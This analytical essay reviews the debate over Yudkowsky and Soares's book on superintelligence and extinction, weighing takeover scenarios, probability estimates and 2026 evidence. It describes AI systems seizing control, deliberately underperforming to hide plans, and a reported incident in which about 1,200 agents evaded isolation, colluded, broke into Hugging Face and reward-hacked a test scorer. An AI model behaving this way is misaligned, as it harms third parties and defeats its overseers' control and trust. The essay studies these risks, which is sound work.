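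Their main historical example is the Human Genome Project. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers used improved methods to map most of the genome in the last two years. This shows that people can remove a bottleneck and then work very fast, but also that thousands of clever people who wanted to go faster still needed thirteen years.

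Einstein is their other example. Astronomers didn't test general relativity on new data until an eclipse in 1919, more than three years after he published it. The delay mattered little, since the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. But physics is a favourable case, because one set of equations covers every planet. A virus that has to pass as a cold in billions of different bodies and cause cancer later depends on very many biological details, and nobody knows whether the existing data contain enough of them.

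Sceptics outside the AI safety community raise the same difficulty. In a discussion on Understanding AI, a newsletter that responded to the book with *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a sceptic distinguishes thinking from "perspiration", which means doing experiments or other work in the physical world. The sceptic grants that a million AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people could come up with a rocket, but says somebody would still have to build it and see whether it flies.

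The sceptic's opponent in that exchange thinks an AI could pay or persuade people to do physical work for it. Those people could run its experiments, though they would still have to wait for cells to grow. Before long, millions of copies of the AI might be working day and night towards a shared goal, which seems dangerous even if a shortage of data limits what each copy can do.

Kraus doubts that inventing microscopic self-replicating factories would be easy, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people. But Harms notes that Sable has no nanotechnology until it controls the planet, unless one counts computer chips, drugs and viruses. Even if the factories proved impossible, Sable would still have won.

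The virus is harder to do without, but slow experiments would only delay it. Delay matters mainly because it gives people time to notice. The delay is therefore a strong objection to the claim that an AI slightly more capable than human experts could take over within months, but a much weaker one if people trust the AI to run their laboratories for ten years.

### Does the definition settle the matter?

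In his reply to Collier, Harms defines the "it" of the title as "a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world". Collier answers that such an AI can take over the world by definition, but that it is not at all clear that every misaligned superintelligence could. She thinks both Harms and the book make unstated assumptions here that they need to defend.

She is right about Harms's wording. If "it" means an AI that can take over, then it can take over by definition. His definition also includes the word "misaligned", so it assumes the claim about alien drives as well. Readers still need to know whether such an AI can be built and whether it will be.

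The book's definition of ASI requires an AI to exceed every human at almost every mental task. An AI could do that and still lose to eight billion people with armies, power switches and AIs of their own, so the definition alone doesn't establish that ASI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need their sixth chapter, which argues that humanity would lose. Kraus also quotes a more demanding description from the book, "smarter than humanity collectively". A takeover by that kind of AI is much more plausible, but it might arrive a good deal later than one that only beats each human individually.

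Harms wanted his definition to support the one-shot claim, where it is less of a problem. A commenter under his post puts the claim more carefully by separating ASI from a "sufficiently critical try", meaning an attempt in which people lose control of the world if the alignment fails. Whether an attempt is critical depends on the AI's abilities and on how well people can contain it. People get only one such attempt by definition, but the definition doesn't establish that one will ever happen.

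The commenter describes two ways a critic could reply. The first is that checks and balances might grow along with AI, so that no single system could ever take over, even if it were misaligned. The second is that, by the time of the critical attempt, earlier AIs and better institutions might have made success on the first try much more plausible. The gradualist who compared AI to genetically enhanced people takes the first position.

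Another commenter doubts that people would keep control for long, even with a chain of AIs supervising other AIs. For some years, a human working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human only adds mistakes. The commenter expects human control of AI to disappear in a similar way, and people may have good reasons to give it up. At a conference in 2015, a campaigner against autonomous weapons proposed that computers should never make life-or-death decisions. A man who worked on software for allocating donor organs objected, because he was proud that a fair system made those decisions instead of people who might be biased or corrupt.

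If people hand over control like this, an AI doesn't need to win a fight. That makes an eventual loss of control easier to believe, even if Kraus and Collier are right about how hard a coup would be. But losing control this way might take decades, and the possibility doesn't show that the first ASI could overthrow anyone.

### Why would the winner kill everyone?

Yudkowsky and Soares think the basic argument for extinction is very short. Their fifth chapter opens with a parable about aliens who care how many stones are in their nests. Collier quotes their conclusion that letting humans thrive would not be "the best, most efficient way" for an ASI to get what it wants. They argue that an ASI would no more make sure humans thrive than people make sure their homes contain a prime number of stones.

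The comparison explains why an indifferent ASI wouldn't go out of its way to keep people alive, but not why they would die. Nobody counts the stones in their home, but some homes contain a prime number by accident, and nobody removes a stone to prevent it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also has to argue that whatever the ASI did would be incompatible with human life. At the end of the Sable story, people die because the AI covers the Earth, including the places where they live, with power plants and solar panels.

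Collier lists five objections that the chapter answers, and she finds some of the answers better than others. One objection is that humans might be useful to an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* that the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910, although horses were still useful for some farm work and for sport. They say a similar fall in the human population would be the worst thing that has ever happened to humanity, and that an ASI would eventually find a more efficient use for the matter and energy in human bodies. This argument is convincing about the long run, though Sable needs people for years to keep its power on.

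Another objection is that an AI might trade with humans. This objection relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Suppose an ASI can make 1,000 chips or 1,000 loaves of bread in an hour, and a person can make 1 chip or 5 loaves. To make a loaf, the ASI gives up a whole chip, but the person gives up only a fifth of one. If the person trades the ASI two loaves for a chip, both gain.

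Yudkowsky answered the argument from comparative advantage before the book came out, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The principle compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the possibility that the stronger party will take what it wants. Europeans could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land could be worth more to them than anything its owners produced. In the bread example, if the ASI could bake 50 loaves an hour with the land and sunlight the person uses to bake 5, it would do better to take the farm. This answer works if an ASI can take the farm easily and doesn't mind doing so.

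An AI might have a use for modified humans. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that edits humanity to suit its tastes and preserves the result. They compare this to nature lovers who, given the chance, might edit child-killing mosquitoes out of nature. The efficiency argument applies here too, since an AI redesigning humans for a purpose would have little reason to stop at something recognisably human.

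Humans might also survive as pets, but only if an ASI cared about humans in particular, because it could invent better pets. The authors agree that people kept some horses because they liked them, but they think far fewer would have survived if someone had invented artificial horses that were cheaper, more convenient and more affectionate.

The last of the five objections is that an AI might not care enough about people to bother killing them. Soares replied to a similar idea before the book, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he argued that humans left to themselves could build a rival superintelligence. An AI could watch everyone on Earth forever to prevent this, but he thinks it would be easier to take people apart for materials. His reply depends on how hard the watching would be, and an AI that controlled every chip factory might find it very easy.

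### Monkeys, and a small amount of care

Transformer's reviewer isn't satisfied with the book's explanation of why a superintelligent AI's goals would necessarily lead to extermination. The reviewer observes that humans dominate other animals but keep monkeys around, even though eliminating them might serve human aims better. A reader replied that human activity has endangered more than half of all primate species. A few conservationists have tried to help, but humanity as a whole has valued the timber and farmland more.

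The monkey example counts against the claim that everyone would die, because many monkeys are still alive, though the reader is right that human restraint hasn't protected them very well. If an ASI treated people as people treat monkeys, most of humanity might die, and the rest would live wherever the AI had no use for the land.

An ASI that cared only slightly about people might still let them live, since doing so might take almost none of its resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, which is not a review of the book, argues that people may well lose control permanently but go on living, possibly in comfort, if AIs value human welfare even slightly. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI could leave the Earth all of its sunlight by setting aside less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

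Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an ASI would care even that much. Before the book, Soares wrote that making an AI care a tiny amount is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In the supplement, he and Yudkowsky add that an AI might care in the wrong way, which they illustrate with scenarios they don't present as predictions. Even if it wanted "free people getting what they want", it might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them instead.

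The illustrations give good reasons not to rely on an AI's slight affection, but people survive in several of them. They support the claim that the future would probably be bad, which is weaker than the claim that everyone would die. The stronger claim requires developers to miss their target almost completely, leaving the AI with nothing like concern for people, so it depends again on how alien the AI's drives would be.

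Yudkowsky and Soares care less about the difference between extinction and confinement than their readers might. They say in a note that confining humanity to a "terrarium" while the rest of the universe went to waste would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale. But a parent worried about whether their children will grow up would find confinement far better than a virus that kills everyone.

Collier reports that AI safety advocates widely agree that an ASI would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but disagree more about whether humans would go extinct. She doesn't say who disagrees. Of the reviewers, Transformer's comes closest to accepting takeover while doubting extinction. That reviewer finds the book's core arguments fairly intuitive and objects mainly to the inference that an AI with different goals would exterminate humans.

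A reader who takes this view can't accept the title as it stands. Someone who grants that an ASI will be misaligned, and is 95 percent sure that it would take over and 80 percent sure that it would then kill everyone, should put the chance of extinction at 76 percent. The same person could still support the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, because a 95 percent chance of losing control of the world forever is reason enough for many people not to build ASI.

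## The view that no single premise carries the argument

Reviewers have called each of the last four premises the one the book depends on. Some of the book's defenders think looking for such a premise is a mistake. Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true*, separates three questions that he thinks critics conflate: whether the book's arguments are sound, whether its title is true, and whether governments should shut AI development down. He finds the arguments sound but says the title would still be true if more than 95 percent of them were wrong.

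His reason is that people have to solve many diverse, hard and independent problems at once, under severe time pressure. He says people don't usually solve comparable problems as well as ASI would require. Showing that one of the problems is easy, or isn't real, doesn't remove the others.

Wildeford's list looks like a conjunctive argument, in which every premise has to hold for everyone to die. In Kendiukhov's version, everyone lives only if people solve every problem, so a single unsolved one is enough for disaster. Soares took the same view before the book came out, when people kept telling him that the catastrophe he expected seemed to depend on an unlikely sequence of events. He answered that they had it backwards. He thinks most possible futures end in ruin and that avoiding it is difficult.

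MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) uses the same kind of reasoning for a smaller claim, that an AI capable of science and engineering could quickly outperform humans. It argues that any one of several advantages would be enough. Engineers can optimise an AI directly for mathematics or engineering, which evolution never did with human brains. Software improves with more computing power. Training an AI also takes far more computing power than running it, so a company with enough to train one can run many copies. Even if someone proved that AIs will never think faster than people, the other advantages would still support the claim.

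### How many arguments can fail?

MIRI's argument is robust because all of the advantages support one claim, but the book has to support several: that an ASI would have alien drives, that safety work would fall short, that the ASI would win, and that it would leave nobody alive. A good argument can replace another for the same claim, but not for a different one. For example, if every argument that an AI would want a war against humanity failed, three excellent arguments that it could win one would not make up for that.

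As an invented example, suppose the book needs five claims and has 20 arguments for each, and that one sound argument is enough to establish a claim. If 95 of the 100 arguments fail, the conclusion can still stand, but only if each of the remaining five supports a different claim. If arguments fail at random, that happens about 4 percent of the time. Failures probably aren't random, since the best arguments are more likely to survive, but someone still has to check that each claim has a sound argument left.

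Kendiukhov could reply that he is counting problems developers have to solve, not arguments for steps in a chain. Five unsolved problems could be enough to kill everyone. But on that reading, his conclusion depends on how hard the five are and whether they are as independent as he says, and his short post doesn't argue for their independence.

### Multiplying along the chain

One blogger who reviewed the book describes five things that might stop misaligned AI from killing or disempowering everyone, and estimates the chance that each one works if the others don't. Multiplying the chances of failure (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8) gives a 2.6 percent risk that all five fail.

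The first two columns of the table give the blogger's estimates. The last column shows what the risk would be if the blogger stopped counting on the way out in that row and all those above it.

| Way out | Chance that it works | Risk without it or those above it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary training is enough to prevent catastrophic misalignment | 70% | 9.6% |
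| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 32% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 80% |
| The AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 100% |

The blogger disagrees most with Yudkowsky and Soares about ordinary training, which the blogger thinks will probably produce a friendly AI. If the blogger gave up that hope but kept the other four estimates, the risk would rise only to 8.6 percent, and conceding any other single premise instead would not raise it above that. A person has to change their mind about several premises to get from the blogger's view to near-certainty, so Kendiukhov is right that this particular dispute has no single crux.

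The 2.6 percent also measures overall risk rather than the probability that the book's thesis is true. The title begins with "if", so the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence doesn't count against the thesis. The caveated thesis also sets aside the chance of better alignment methods. The blogger gives about a 30 percent chance to catastrophic misalignment by default, meaning that building a superintelligence with roughly current methods would kill or disempower everyone. Apart from the word "disempower", this is very close to the caveated thesis. Someone can therefore put the overall risk at 2.6 percent and still give the book's thesis a chance of nearly 30 percent.

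### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky has long objected to estimates of this kind. His standard example, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each. Multiplying six 50 percent chances gives just under 2 percent.

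By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's figures, he should then have had at most a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75 percent. Silver may have been right in 2015 that Trump was unlikely to win the nomination, but he was wrong to assume that a candidate who had passed the first four stages would still have only an even chance at the fifth.

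According to a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the main error is multiplying the wrong probabilities. The probability of passing each later stage should assume that every earlier stage has already been passed. Silver was probably picturing the Trump of 2015 in the later contests, rather than the Trump who had just won the earlier ones. Even people who know this rule find it hard to adjust their beliefs enough for an event they are only imagining.

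People are also reluctant to give high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 80 percent for any stage will give a ten-stage event at most about 11 percent, however likely it is. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* warns that people who have read about overconfidence are especially at risk, because 90 percent sounds rash to them even when it is correct. It also warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. Yudkowsky says he has never used this method and recommends that nobody else use it.

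A good reply to this is that the method is valid. The probability that four things all happen is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on. One commenter calls the habit of dismissing such calculations the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", and very good forecasters use them routinely. A critic who identifies the fallacy therefore still has to show which number in the estimate is wrong.

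Another writer has accused the blogger of the fallacy. The blogger says that each estimate assumes the other ways out have failed, which avoids the simplest version of the error, but the estimates may still not account enough for those failures. The blogger expects better alignment methods to work 70 percent of the time even after ordinary training has failed. Those methods include directing an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many different environments, and both would look much less promising if ordinary training had already failed. Interpretability tools and lie detectors might still work, so the chance shouldn't drop to zero. Lowering it from 70 to 40 percent doubles the final risk to 5.2 percent, which is still far from Yudkowsky's conclusion.

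The same mistake can also exaggerate a risk. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a forum post, makes this point. A motivated pessimist can keep adding routes to disaster, just as a motivated sceptic can keep adding stages. Ten independent routes with a 20 percent chance each make disaster 89 percent likely, but if the correct figure for each route is 10 percent, the total is only 65 percent.

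### Four problems or one?

Kendiukhov's argument is strong if the problems are independent. Suppose there are four problems and people have a 70 percent chance of solving each. The chance of solving all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24 percent. With ten such problems, it falls below 3 percent. A person can therefore be very worried about the whole list without believing that any one problem is especially hard.

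Now suppose that all four solutions depend on one assumption, such as that researchers will be able to read an AI's plans, and that this assumption has a 70 percent chance of being true. The solutions all work if it is true and all fail if it is false. The chance of solving all four problems is then still 70 percent, and it would be the same for any number of problems that depended on the same assumption.

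The same correction applies to an argument for doom. If five premises are independent and each is 90 percent likely, the probability that all five are true is 59 percent. The blogger uses this figure to show how quickly doubt builds up. But if all five follow from one underlying claim that is 90 percent likely, the conclusion is 90 percent likely too. Critics who multiply the probabilities of the premises and defenders who count unsolved problems both assume independence, and an extra premise or problem matters only to the extent that it is independent of the others.

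One commenter illustrates this with a jar of jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue. Someone who multiplies one third by itself 100 times will conclude that drawing 100 blue beans is practically impossible. The real chance is one in three, because after the first blue bean, the rest are certain to be blue.

Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes a serious case of this error. A paediatrician estimated the chance of two crib deaths in one family, the Clarks, by multiplying the chance of one such death, about 1 in 8,500, by itself to get 1 in 73 million. But crib deaths tend to run in families, perhaps because of shared genes or environment, so one death makes a second more likely than he assumed.

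Soares imagines a reader accusing him of the reverse of Silver's mistake, and he agrees that the problems on his own list are correlated. Some solutions could also replace others, since a very good technical solution might make worldwide coordination unnecessary. But he thinks the main thing the problems have in common is that humanity handles such matters badly. His example is the early response to COVID, when the US government blocked private testing. He therefore accepts that listing more problems can't lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be.

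He says his whole argument would fail if humanity rapidly became far more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else. This is surprising in a defence of the many-problems view, because it comes close to naming a single premise that the argument depends on. If there were a one in ten chance that people will become competent enough to solve every problem, the chance of survival would be at least 10 percent, no matter how many problems there were.

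Competence can't be the only shared assumption, since a competent civilisation might still find that alignment takes a century. But it would also be more likely to notice this and wait, so competence is relevant to several of the earlier disputes, including whether companies use the safety methods they have and whether governments act on a warning. Kendiukhov's diverse problems probably do differ in their technical details, but the same few companies and governments have to solve nearly all of them.

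### "Will" and "might"

Which premises the argument needs depends on how strong a conclusion the reader wants. *Contra Collier on IABIED* and its comments show that this can depend on a single word. Collier objects there that Yudkowsky and Soares explain why current techniques will fail, when their evidence shows only that the techniques might fail. She already accepts that the danger is unacceptable, but says that showing no current plan can work at all is a substantially higher bar.

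Harms suspected that he and Collier were applying different standards. He thought she read the book as an argument that doom is obvious, and so criticised it for not being watertight, while he read it as an argument that doom will happen. He also mentioned that he and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky, so even the book's own organisation is divided about whether doom will happen.

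The many-problems defence is enough to support the claim that everyone might die, which requires only a few plausible ways for things to go wrong and some doubt that people will deal with all of them. No single objection from the earlier sections removes that doubt. But each objection matters to the stronger claim that everyone will die, because any way out with a moderate chance of working limits the risk.

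The estimates that people have published vary enormously, partly because they are estimates of different things.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI, as Alexander understands it | about 95–99% | AI wipes out humanity |
| Soares, before the book | over 90% | Ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes |
| Alexander | under 25% | "Doom", which he doesn't define further |
| MacAskill | 1–10% | Existential risk from AI, depending on the definition |
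| The blogger with five ways out | 2.6% | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone |

Carlsmith reached a similarly low figure in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, which put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent or more. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed with "at least" 5 percent but thought the number much too low. The blogger also notes that the median AI expert estimated about 5 percent in 2023, while superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, were usually below 1 percent. But superforecasters have badly underestimated AI progress, so their low figures are only weakly reassuring.

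Even modest doubt about an extreme estimate of the chance of doom should change it, whether the estimate is high or low. The blogger gives the example of someone who estimates 1 percent but comes to think there is a 2 percent chance that the right figure is 30 percent and an 8 percent chance that it is zero. That person should move up to 1.5 percent. Someone who is 99 percent sure of doom but sees a 10 percent chance that the right figure is 25 percent should move down to about 92 percent. Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent allows almost no chance that his whole way of thinking about the question is wrong, although several well-informed people who share many of his fears think it is.

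### How much risk is enough?

Alexander thinks it is much harder to argue that the danger is negligible than to argue for a lower estimate of it. In what he considers a reasonable case for calm, smarter-than-human AI may take many years to build, more years to spread through the economy, and longer still to overcome humans' initial advantages. The dangerous moment could then be a century away, and people may have better alignment methods by that time. But he finds it hard to assign probabilities to these delays without leaving at least a 5 to 10 percent chance of the full nightmare scenario within ten years.

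Kendiukhov thinks extraordinary precautions are justified if the risk isn't negligible and the stakes are astronomical, even if nobody is 99 percent sure of doom. He asks critics to explain why finding faults in the book's arguments would justify rejecting the claim in its title or its proposed shutdown.

Alexander writes in his review that people hear many warnings that would change everything if true, such as those about falling sperm counts, dying bees or collapsing birth rates, and that hardly anyone can be 90 percent sure each one is false. Acting on all of them would upend society repeatedly. Fear of overpopulation led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people, and the predicted disaster never came. But people also ignored early warnings about COVID. Alexander has no simple rule for telling the cases apart, though he thinks AI deserves more concern than most because people might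 not be able to react once a superintelligence exists.

The same question comes up in Bensinger's argument with MacAskill. Bensinger doubts that anyone can be more than 90 percent sure of all MacAskill's assumptions, but he says he isn't just multiplying five numbers, which would be the multiple-stage fallacy. He compares accepting the remaining risk to putting your family on a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Someone might do that to escape a war zone, he says, but they would be desperate for an alternative and would say so loudly.

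MacAskill accepts that the risk is serious. He suggests a range of 1 to 40 percent for the view he wants to defend, and he recommends doing many things that each help a little, including measures to slow an intelligence explosion. He objects that a 10 percent risk doesn't lead to the book's advice. Someone could logically believe that the risk is 10 percent and that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but he doesn't know anyone who believes both.

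A simplified example illustrates the disagreement. Suppose that a campaign for a global halt has a one in twenty chance of succeeding, and that a halt would remove the danger completely. If the risk is 10 percent, the campaign lowers it to 9.5 percent. Smaller measures that would halve the risk, to 5 percent, are then the better use of effort for anyone who has to choose. If the risk is 99 percent and smaller measures do nothing, the campaign is better, since it lowers the risk to about 94 percent. But if smaller measures could halve even a 99 percent risk, they would again be the better option. The choice depends more on how well the alternatives work than on how high the risk is.

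Bensinger and Kendiukhov therefore have a good argument for drastic precautions, but to show that the precaution should be a halt, they also need the premise that nothing else people do before ASI arrives will help much, which Shlegeris rejects. One reader challenged MacAskill on this point, asking how a collection of small measures could ever delay ASI by decades or produce an ASI that doesn't kill everyone.

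Collier thinks such differences matter because even slightly different stories of an AI takeover call for different research and policies. Bensinger gives them less weight. In a conversation with Shlegeris after the exchange, he listed points he hoped MacAskill and MIRI agreed on, such as that the companies are wildly irresponsible and that governments should closely monitor computing power. He said these mattered overwhelmingly more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20 to 50 percent or higher. Shlegeris agreed that decisions depend mainly on weaker claims like these. But he said Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to build their book around a much stronger claim, and he thought critics could fairly respond to it.

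## What recent AI systems show about the disputed premises

Nobody has built the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, so nobody can test directly whether it would kill everyone. But three of the disputed premises also have implications for weaker systems, and by October 2026 there was far more evidence about those systems than reviewers had when the book came out.

### A steady index and a sudden score

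Collier expects AI to keep improving fairly steadily, with each model resembling the one before it. Frequent large jumps would be evidence against her view. Soares's view is harder to disprove, because the "sharp left turn" he describes could come after years of smooth progress. A record of smooth progress would therefore slightly favour Collier's view without refuting his.

The broadest record is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one scale to compare models from different years. From 2023 to early 2025, the best conventional language models gained about 6 points a year. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then, the best models have gained about 14 points a year, at a nearly constant rate.

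The arrival of reasoning models is the nearest thing to a jump in this record. Epoch's trend line for them begins at 137.3, when its line for the older kind of model was at about 132.6. The difference equals roughly nine months of progress at the old rate, though the margins of error overlap. Human researchers developed reasoning models, so a modest jump can happen without an intelligence explosion. Progress was faster afterwards but still regular.

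ARC-AGI-3 is a test that puts an AI into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the AI has to work out both the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI scored 0.50 percent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the test. ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what the best models can do.

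The table compares the two measures. The ARC-AGI-3 score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and the other three come from ARC Prize. Epoch published its index value for Astra separately, after the model's release.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Epoch index | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 155.0 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 161.1 | 7.8% |
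| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 167 | 62.7% |

Epoch fitted its trend line before Astra came out. Extended to 3 September, the line gave 165.3, with a 90 percent chance that the next leading model would fall between 162.0 and 170.8. Astra transformed the results on one test, but its index score of 167 was close to the trend and well within that range.

Much of the contrast could come from the way odds convert to percentages. Suppose each extra index point multiplies a model's odds of success on a test by 1.62. A model that scores 0.5 percent has odds of 1 to 199. Six points later, its odds are about 1 to 11 and its score is 8 percent. After another six points, its score is 62 percent. The odds grew at the same rate throughout, but nearly all the gain in the score came in the second half.

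A curve of this kind, drawn through Opus 4.6 and Astra, predicts about 9 percent for Sol and 11 percent for Opus 5. Sol scored close to the predicted figure, but Opus 5 scored almost three times its predicted figure. Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 was nearly four times Sol's, although the two are half a point apart on the index. The curve is only a rough illustration based on two models, but it suggests that smooth improvement explains part of the leap, and that scores on a single test can also change in ways the index doesn't predict.

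An index built from many such tests can rise steadily because scores on some tests start to climb just as scores on others reach their maximum. Progress is also uneven across tests that seem similar. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) described a test based on a complex board game in which AI struggled to learn from experience.

Features specific to ARC-AGI-3 also make abrupt gains more likely. It measures how many actions a player needs, as well as whether the player finishes. ARC Prize found that the best models show a "more binary-like pattern", in which a model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works. A small improvement in understanding can therefore raise the score a lot.

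Astra's score also depends on the software around the model. Its 62.7 percent came from the Standard harness, a minimal set-up in which a model has to choose which notes to carry forward. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a set-up that preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. It still scored 96.7 percent in that second set-up with its reasoning setting at "none", compared with 17.5 percent at "low" in the Standard harness.

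Astra's result is relevant to Alexander's complaint that Sable gets smarter through a technique nobody has justified. Astra's developers could raise its ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points without retraining it, by changing how it kept track of its work. The change wasn't parallel scaling, and ARC-AGI-3 is a set of closed puzzles with fixed rules, but the gain shows that a finished model can have much more ability than one way of running it reveals.

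ARC Prize had also expected people to remain more efficient than AI even when AI could solve the games. Six months later, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels. If a test's designers can misjudge which human advantage will last, a smooth index is a poor guide to when a particular ability will arrive. This fits Yudkowsky's argument that smooth progress can have sudden effects.

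On the other hand, the scores in the table did give some warning. Anyone who ran ARC-AGI-3 on each new model would have seen scores of 8 percent and then 30 percent before 63 percent. Developers could watch other dangerous abilities in the same way if they think of the right test and the AI does its best on it, though an AI that was learning to conceal its plans might deliberately do worse.

### Is AI research feeding on itself?

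An intelligence explosion could also break the trend. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how close AI is to a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which it would keep speeding up its own progress even if companies added no more researchers or computing power. They point out that automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee this, because new ideas might become harder to find or the work might run short of something else, such as data.

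Their model follows a loop. Better AI makes research more productive, research yields more efficient algorithms, and more efficient algorithms make better AI. The acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of these three links, multiplied together, come to more than 1:

(algorithmic progress from research) × (research from better AI) × (better AI from algorithms) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues put the first link at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They put the third at about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index. The middle link must then be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra index point has to make research about 15 percent more productive, because that is roughly what it takes to produce the next point.

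They have almost no direct evidence about the middle link, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. That is too weak to sustain the effect, because each point would lead to little more than half a point of further progress.

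The estimate depends on two doubtful assumptions: that the engineers judged their own productivity accurately, and that the gain was spread evenly across the points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their productivity. If the true gain was twofold, the figure falls to about 4 percent a point. But if all of a fourfold gain came in the last eight points, each of those points was worth 19 percent, and the loop was already strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues think the link is probably getting stronger.

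Other evidence suggests that AI is becoming more useful to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which its model Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. They also give several reasons why a speed-up might stall. For example, some improved algorithms help only when a company trains with more computing power. Without more chips, progress would eventually stop however good the algorithms became.

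METR (2026), which measures AI's abilities and risks, published a note on the paper with the conclusions of two of its authors. They find the evidence for these bottlenecks less than overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

The straight line on Epoch's index is weaker evidence against such an acceleration than it seems. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI progress feeds on itself with how quickly further progress gets harder. Its measure resembles the reproduction number of a disease. An outbreak grows if each case leads to more than one other, which can happen while there are still only a few patients. AI could likewise begin to amplify its own progress before anybody sees a speed-up, and fast progress could also have a cause other than self-amplification.

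*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the most extreme version of an intelligence explosion, in which AI's abilities shoot towards infinity. The time each round of improvement takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero, so training and testing a new model would have to become almost instant. Progress could still be faster than exponential without that, and this might be fast enough to overwhelm the people trying to make AI safe.

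So far, the evidence fits Collier's picture of fast but fairly regular progress. It can't rule out the break that Soares expects at a higher level of ability. Neither the index nor ARC-AGI-3 measures whether the safety methods that work on one generation of AI will work on the next, which is the central question in the dispute.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

If training gives AIs alien drives, they should be determined to pursue things their developers didn't want. Collier would expect their motives to look more familiar, and MacAskill would expect developers to be able to correct them. These predictions overlap, because an AI can pursue an understandable goal that its developers never intended.

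The most serious incident of 2026 falls in that overlap. In July, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they communicated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research found when they spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident afterwards.

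About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and some 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. noze says the investigators concluded that the agents wanted to understand how ExploitGym's scorer worked. An early report in The Decoder said instead that they had broken in to steal solutions to the test.

In his summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days on organised research into how to make the scorer accept their cheating. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* calls this "reward hacking", which means getting credit for a task without doing it as intended.

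The motive for the attack is easy to understand, much like that of a student who breaks into a school office to find out how the teachers mark an exam. It looks nothing like the preferences of the later versions of Mink, the book's chatbot, whose favourite conversations barely involve people. If the attack is a guide to what training produces, Collier is right that the results so far are more familiar than alien.

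But the incident also matches what Yudkowsky and Soares say about AIs that pursue the wrong target with determination, and it shows that even a familiar motive can do a lot of damage if nothing restrains it. OpenAI wanted to know how good its agents were at cybersecurity. The agents instead worked for days on getting a good mark, and they harmed another company along the way.

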